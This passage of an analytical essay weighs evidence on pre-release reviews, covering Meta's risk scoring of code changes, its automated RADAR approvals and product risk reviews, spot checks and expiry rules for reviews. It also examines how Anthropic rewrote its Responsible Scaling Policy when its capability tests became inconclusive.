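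The case for reviewing only the 40 launches with the highest risk scores depends on how well the score predicts flaws and how many flaws reviews catch. If the score is no better than chance, those launches contain two flaws instead of seven, and reviewing them loses about $210,000. If a test with planted problems shows that reviews catch 30% of flaws instead of 60%, the gain shrinks to about $24,000. The company can test both within months, so it should do that before debating the other assumptions.

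The decision also depends on whose losses the company counts. The company pays for a delayed launch, but rejected applicants bear much of the harm from an unfair hiring tool. If the company counted only its own losses and put them at $50,000 per flaw, it would conclude that it should review nothing.

### Sorting code changes by risk

Meta has published detailed evidence on sorting code changes by risk. At busy times such as Black Friday, it limits or suspends changes to its live systems. Experts used to choose which parts of the code to freeze, but this also blocked harmless changes to those parts, such as an edited comment. Meta later replaced their list with a statistical model.

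*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on about 181,000 past changes at Meta, 305 of which had caused severe faults. Each model ranked the changes by risk, and the researchers counted how many of those 305 Meta would have stopped by blocking the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of all changes. Blocking the same shares at random would, on average, stop 5%, 10% or 50% of the faulty changes.

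The simple statistical model in use at the time used facts such as how many files a change touched and whether those files had caused faults before. It would have stopped 18.7%, 27.9% and 84.6% of the faults. A language model trained on past changes and their outcomes would have stopped 26.2%, 42.3% and 88.5%. Three other versions based on language models did worse than the statistical model, so a more advanced model isn't necessarily better at sorting changes.

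The best model's results imply the following trade-off.

| Changes, from riskiest to safest | Severe faults | Changes blocked for each fault stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 80 | about 110 |
| Next 5% | 49 | about 180 |
| Next 40% | 141 | about 510 |
| Safest 50% | 35 | about 2,600 |

Even in the riskiest group, more than 99% of the changes were harmless, and the safest half still contained 35 severe faults. The test also used past data, so it can't show how many faults Meta would have prevented. An engineer whose change the model blocks can release the same code after the freeze ends. The fault may then occur on a Monday, when more people are available to fix it, instead of a Saturday.

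Meta (2025) reported that during a major event in 2024 it released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked, with "minimal production impact". At the rates in the 2024 test, 10,000 unsorted changes would cause about 17 severe faults, and 10,000 from the safest half would cause about four. A count of the actual faults would be much more informative than "minimal".

Amazon's Prime Video, which freezes all changes during live events, is considering a similar system. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), Amazon's model caught 78.8% of the risky past changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. The 92.6% figure depends heavily on how common risky changes are. Assuming half of the changes in the test were risky, only about 2% of the changes the model flagged would be risky at Meta's fault rate of 0.17%. Amazon's researchers still planned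 to test the model during live events.

Meta has also run a randomised trial on its riskiest 5% of changes, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues). Over five weeks, 7,813 changes went through a stricter process and 7,981 through the usual one. The stricter process added a recommended reviewer and a warning that engineers could override by giving a reason. Engineers abandoned 13% more changes under it, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to release rose by only 0.45%.

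These results are promising but don't establish that the process prevents faults. The risk score is a model's prediction, and engineers might learn to lower it without making their code safer. An abandoned change might have been dangerous or useful. Paraspatki and colleagues don't report how many incidents each group caused. If about 0.9% of changes caused severe faults, as the 2024 figures imply for the riskiest 5%, a trial of this size could probably have detected a halving of that rate. Meta could check whether the process prevents faults by tracing later incidents back to the two groups.

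### Letting software approve changes

AI has also made human code review harder to sustain. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the amount of code per change roughly doubled, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. For most kinds of change, RADAR checks the change's source and risk score. A language model then reads the code and rejects anything it can't confidently place in a safe category, such as deleting unused code. RADAR has examined more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

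That ratio is weak evidence that software reviews code as well as people do, because only low-risk changes qualify. This is confounding by severity again, but here it makes the lighter review look better. In the 2024 test, the safest half of changes already caused about one-eighth as many severe faults as the riskier half. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal estimate, but add that experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Whether a human would have caught them is the right question, but the experts already knew what had gone wrong. Meta could get a better answer by also sending a random 5% of the eligible changes to human reviewers, which would give it hundreds of comparisons a day.

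RADAR also has a good rule for ending exemptions. Another Meta tool uses AI to make routine code changes from preset instructions. Changes made from a given set of instructions can skip human review only while that set has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reversed its changes.

### Meta's product reviews

Meta has also automated parts of its product reviews, where errors are much harder to measure. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that software would soon handle up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a new feature before it could launch. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually get an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements, and then confirm that it had met the requirements. Meta said it was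 automating only low-risk decisions, but the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* quotes Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, who replied for the company that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance, such as how a product must delete data, and software applies them. Problems that the software flags, or that no rule covers, go to a person.

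Both accounts include the questionnaire and the instant decision, and they differ mostly on how much judgment is left to the software. Software may well apply a clear rule about deleting data more consistently than a busy reviewer would. But the system depends on what the product team discloses, and under the reported plan the team often decides whether to ask for human review. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers aren't privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

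In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk department. In a memo quoted in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, said automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) describes software that fills in key documents in advance, in a programme that handles tens of thousands of reviews a year.

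Better compliance could mean fewer harms, or it could mean only that the forms are more complete. When Meta's code fails severely, investigators trace the fault to a particular change, and the company can use that record to check its risk score. Nobody keeps an equivalent record of which features harmed teenagers. Meta said it audits the automated decisions. The most useful figure from such an audit would be how often the software misses a serious risk that experts find without seeing its decision. Checking 1% of the reviews this way would give hundreds of comparisons a year. Meta should have done this before it cut the staff who could take over the reviews again.

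### Spot checks, earlier reviews and monitoring

Risk sorting and automation both let some launches skip human review, and teams may learn which answers let them skip it. Random spot checks make it riskier for teams to tailor their answers this way. In the worked example, checking 16 of the 160 lower-risk launches before release would cost $208,000, mostly because of delay. Checking them just after release would cost $48,000, which is reasonable if the company can still undo any harm.

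These checks would include a flawed launch only about once every three years, so they couldn't measure precisely how many flaws the risk score misses. They could still reveal that teams often give false answers on the questionnaire, which is more common and easier to spot.

Moving a review earlier reduces delay because the team can keep working while someone reads the design. If this halved the cost of delay for the riskiest 40 launches, the gain would rise from $0.57 million to $0.77 million. However, the reviewer wouldn't have seen the finished product, so the company would still need a short final check of whatever changed after the early approval.

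Monitoring after release can replace part of a review when harm is visible and reversible. RADAR allows some human-written changes to go live before their human review. If monitoring let the invented company fix flaws sooner and halved their cost to $200,000, the gain from reviewing the riskiest 40 launches would fall to about $24,000. A company that adds monitoring should therefore recalculate this gain to decide whether it still needs the review.

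### Setting an expiry date

A company can also set an end date for a review unless somebody produces evidence that it works. This is fair only if the date leaves enough time to show that a good review works. The invented company would need sixteen years of launches for an outcome study, so demanding one within a year would amount to cancelling the review.

A test with planted problems is more realistic. With the invented costs, reviewing the riskiest 40 launches pays for itself if reviewers find more than about 29% of flaws. The company could plant 20 flaws and keep the review if reviewers find at least ten. A review that finds 60% of flaws would pass this test about 87% of the time, while one that finds 29% would pass about 4% of the time.

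The company should also check whether the review changes anything. At the assumed rates, the review should lead to a remedy for about three flawed launches a year. A year with no remedies would have only about a 5% chance of happening, so it would be a good reason to look more closely.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic changed its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, partly because its tests could no longer determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. The first version, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

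Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons for revising its policy when it released version 3.0 on February 24. It said the earlier policy had pushed it to build better software for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

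Another problem was that a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards planned for later levels. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

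Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company sets nonbinding public goals and grades its own progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

It is better for Anthropic to rewrite a rule openly than to keep one it expects to break. But the new policy is weaker in an important way. Under the first version, inadequate safeguards were supposed to stop work, while a missed goal now leads to a poor grade that the company gives itself.

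Anthropic took precautions under uncertainty while they were manageable, then changed the policy before they became extremely burdensome. A company might do this after honestly weighing the benefits and burdens, or because it wanted to escape an inconvenient promise. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by letting outside reviewers comment before it weakens a commitment, and by naming the evidence that would make it restore the stricter rule. Its decision in November to delay pretraining shows that it can still stop without a binding threshold, but outsiders have no rule to hold it to if it decides to go ahead.

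### Who has to prove what

When tests can't show whether a risk is high or low, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. If a developer must prove that a model is safe, the ambiguous biology results are a reason to hold it back. If critics must prove that it is dangerous, the developer can release it. People also disagree about whether supporters of an untested review must prove that it works or critics must prove that it doesn't.

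Some people think a review should expire if nobody has tested whether it works. They argue that it takes time and money every year for an unproven benefit, and that nobody has much reason to test a review that will continue whatever the result. The American ethics boards are evidence for this view, because studies of their effects were still missing after 25 years and a deadline might have led someone to do them.

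But a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody paid for a test, so under this position a manager who dislikes a review could end it by leaving the test out of the budget. Since outcome studies can't cover rare catastrophes, supporters of expiry should accept evidence about the steps between a review and its outcome, such as a good detection rate, decisions that the review changed, and experiments showing that the remedies work.

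Others think that a review meant to prevent rare, irreversible harm should stay even without proof that it works. A company that keeps a useless review wastes money but can drop it next year, while dropping a useful one may lead to an outbreak that nobody can undo. Suppose, for illustration, that one release in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe costing $100 billion, and that a working review would halve the risk. A working review would then be worth $50 million per release. If the review cost $5 million per release, it would be worth keeping if it had more than a one in ten chance of working.

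But this calculation would justify almost any procedure, even a useless one, if its defenders assumed it might prevent a large enough disaster. A useless review can also do harm by occupying experts who could run a better one or by making leaders too confident about a release. Defenders who would keep a review whatever the results aren't relying on evidence that it works. They should be willing to drop or replace it if reviewers miss planted examples of the danger or if no finding would change the release.

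Both sides can accept many of the same tests of whether a review works, so they disagree mainly about what should happen until the results arrive. That should depend on whether people can undo the harm and how much of a burden the review is. A review of ordinary product flaws could reasonably lapse after a year without evidence that it works. A test of whether a model helps people make a virus should continue, but with a deadline for measuring whether the test works. If it doesn't work, it should be replaced with a better test rather than dropped.

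Short reviews also need less evidence to justify them than long ones. Anthropic can easily justify repeating its one-day review of Mythos Preview for later models while it improves the tests, but a six-month delay would need much stronger evidence.
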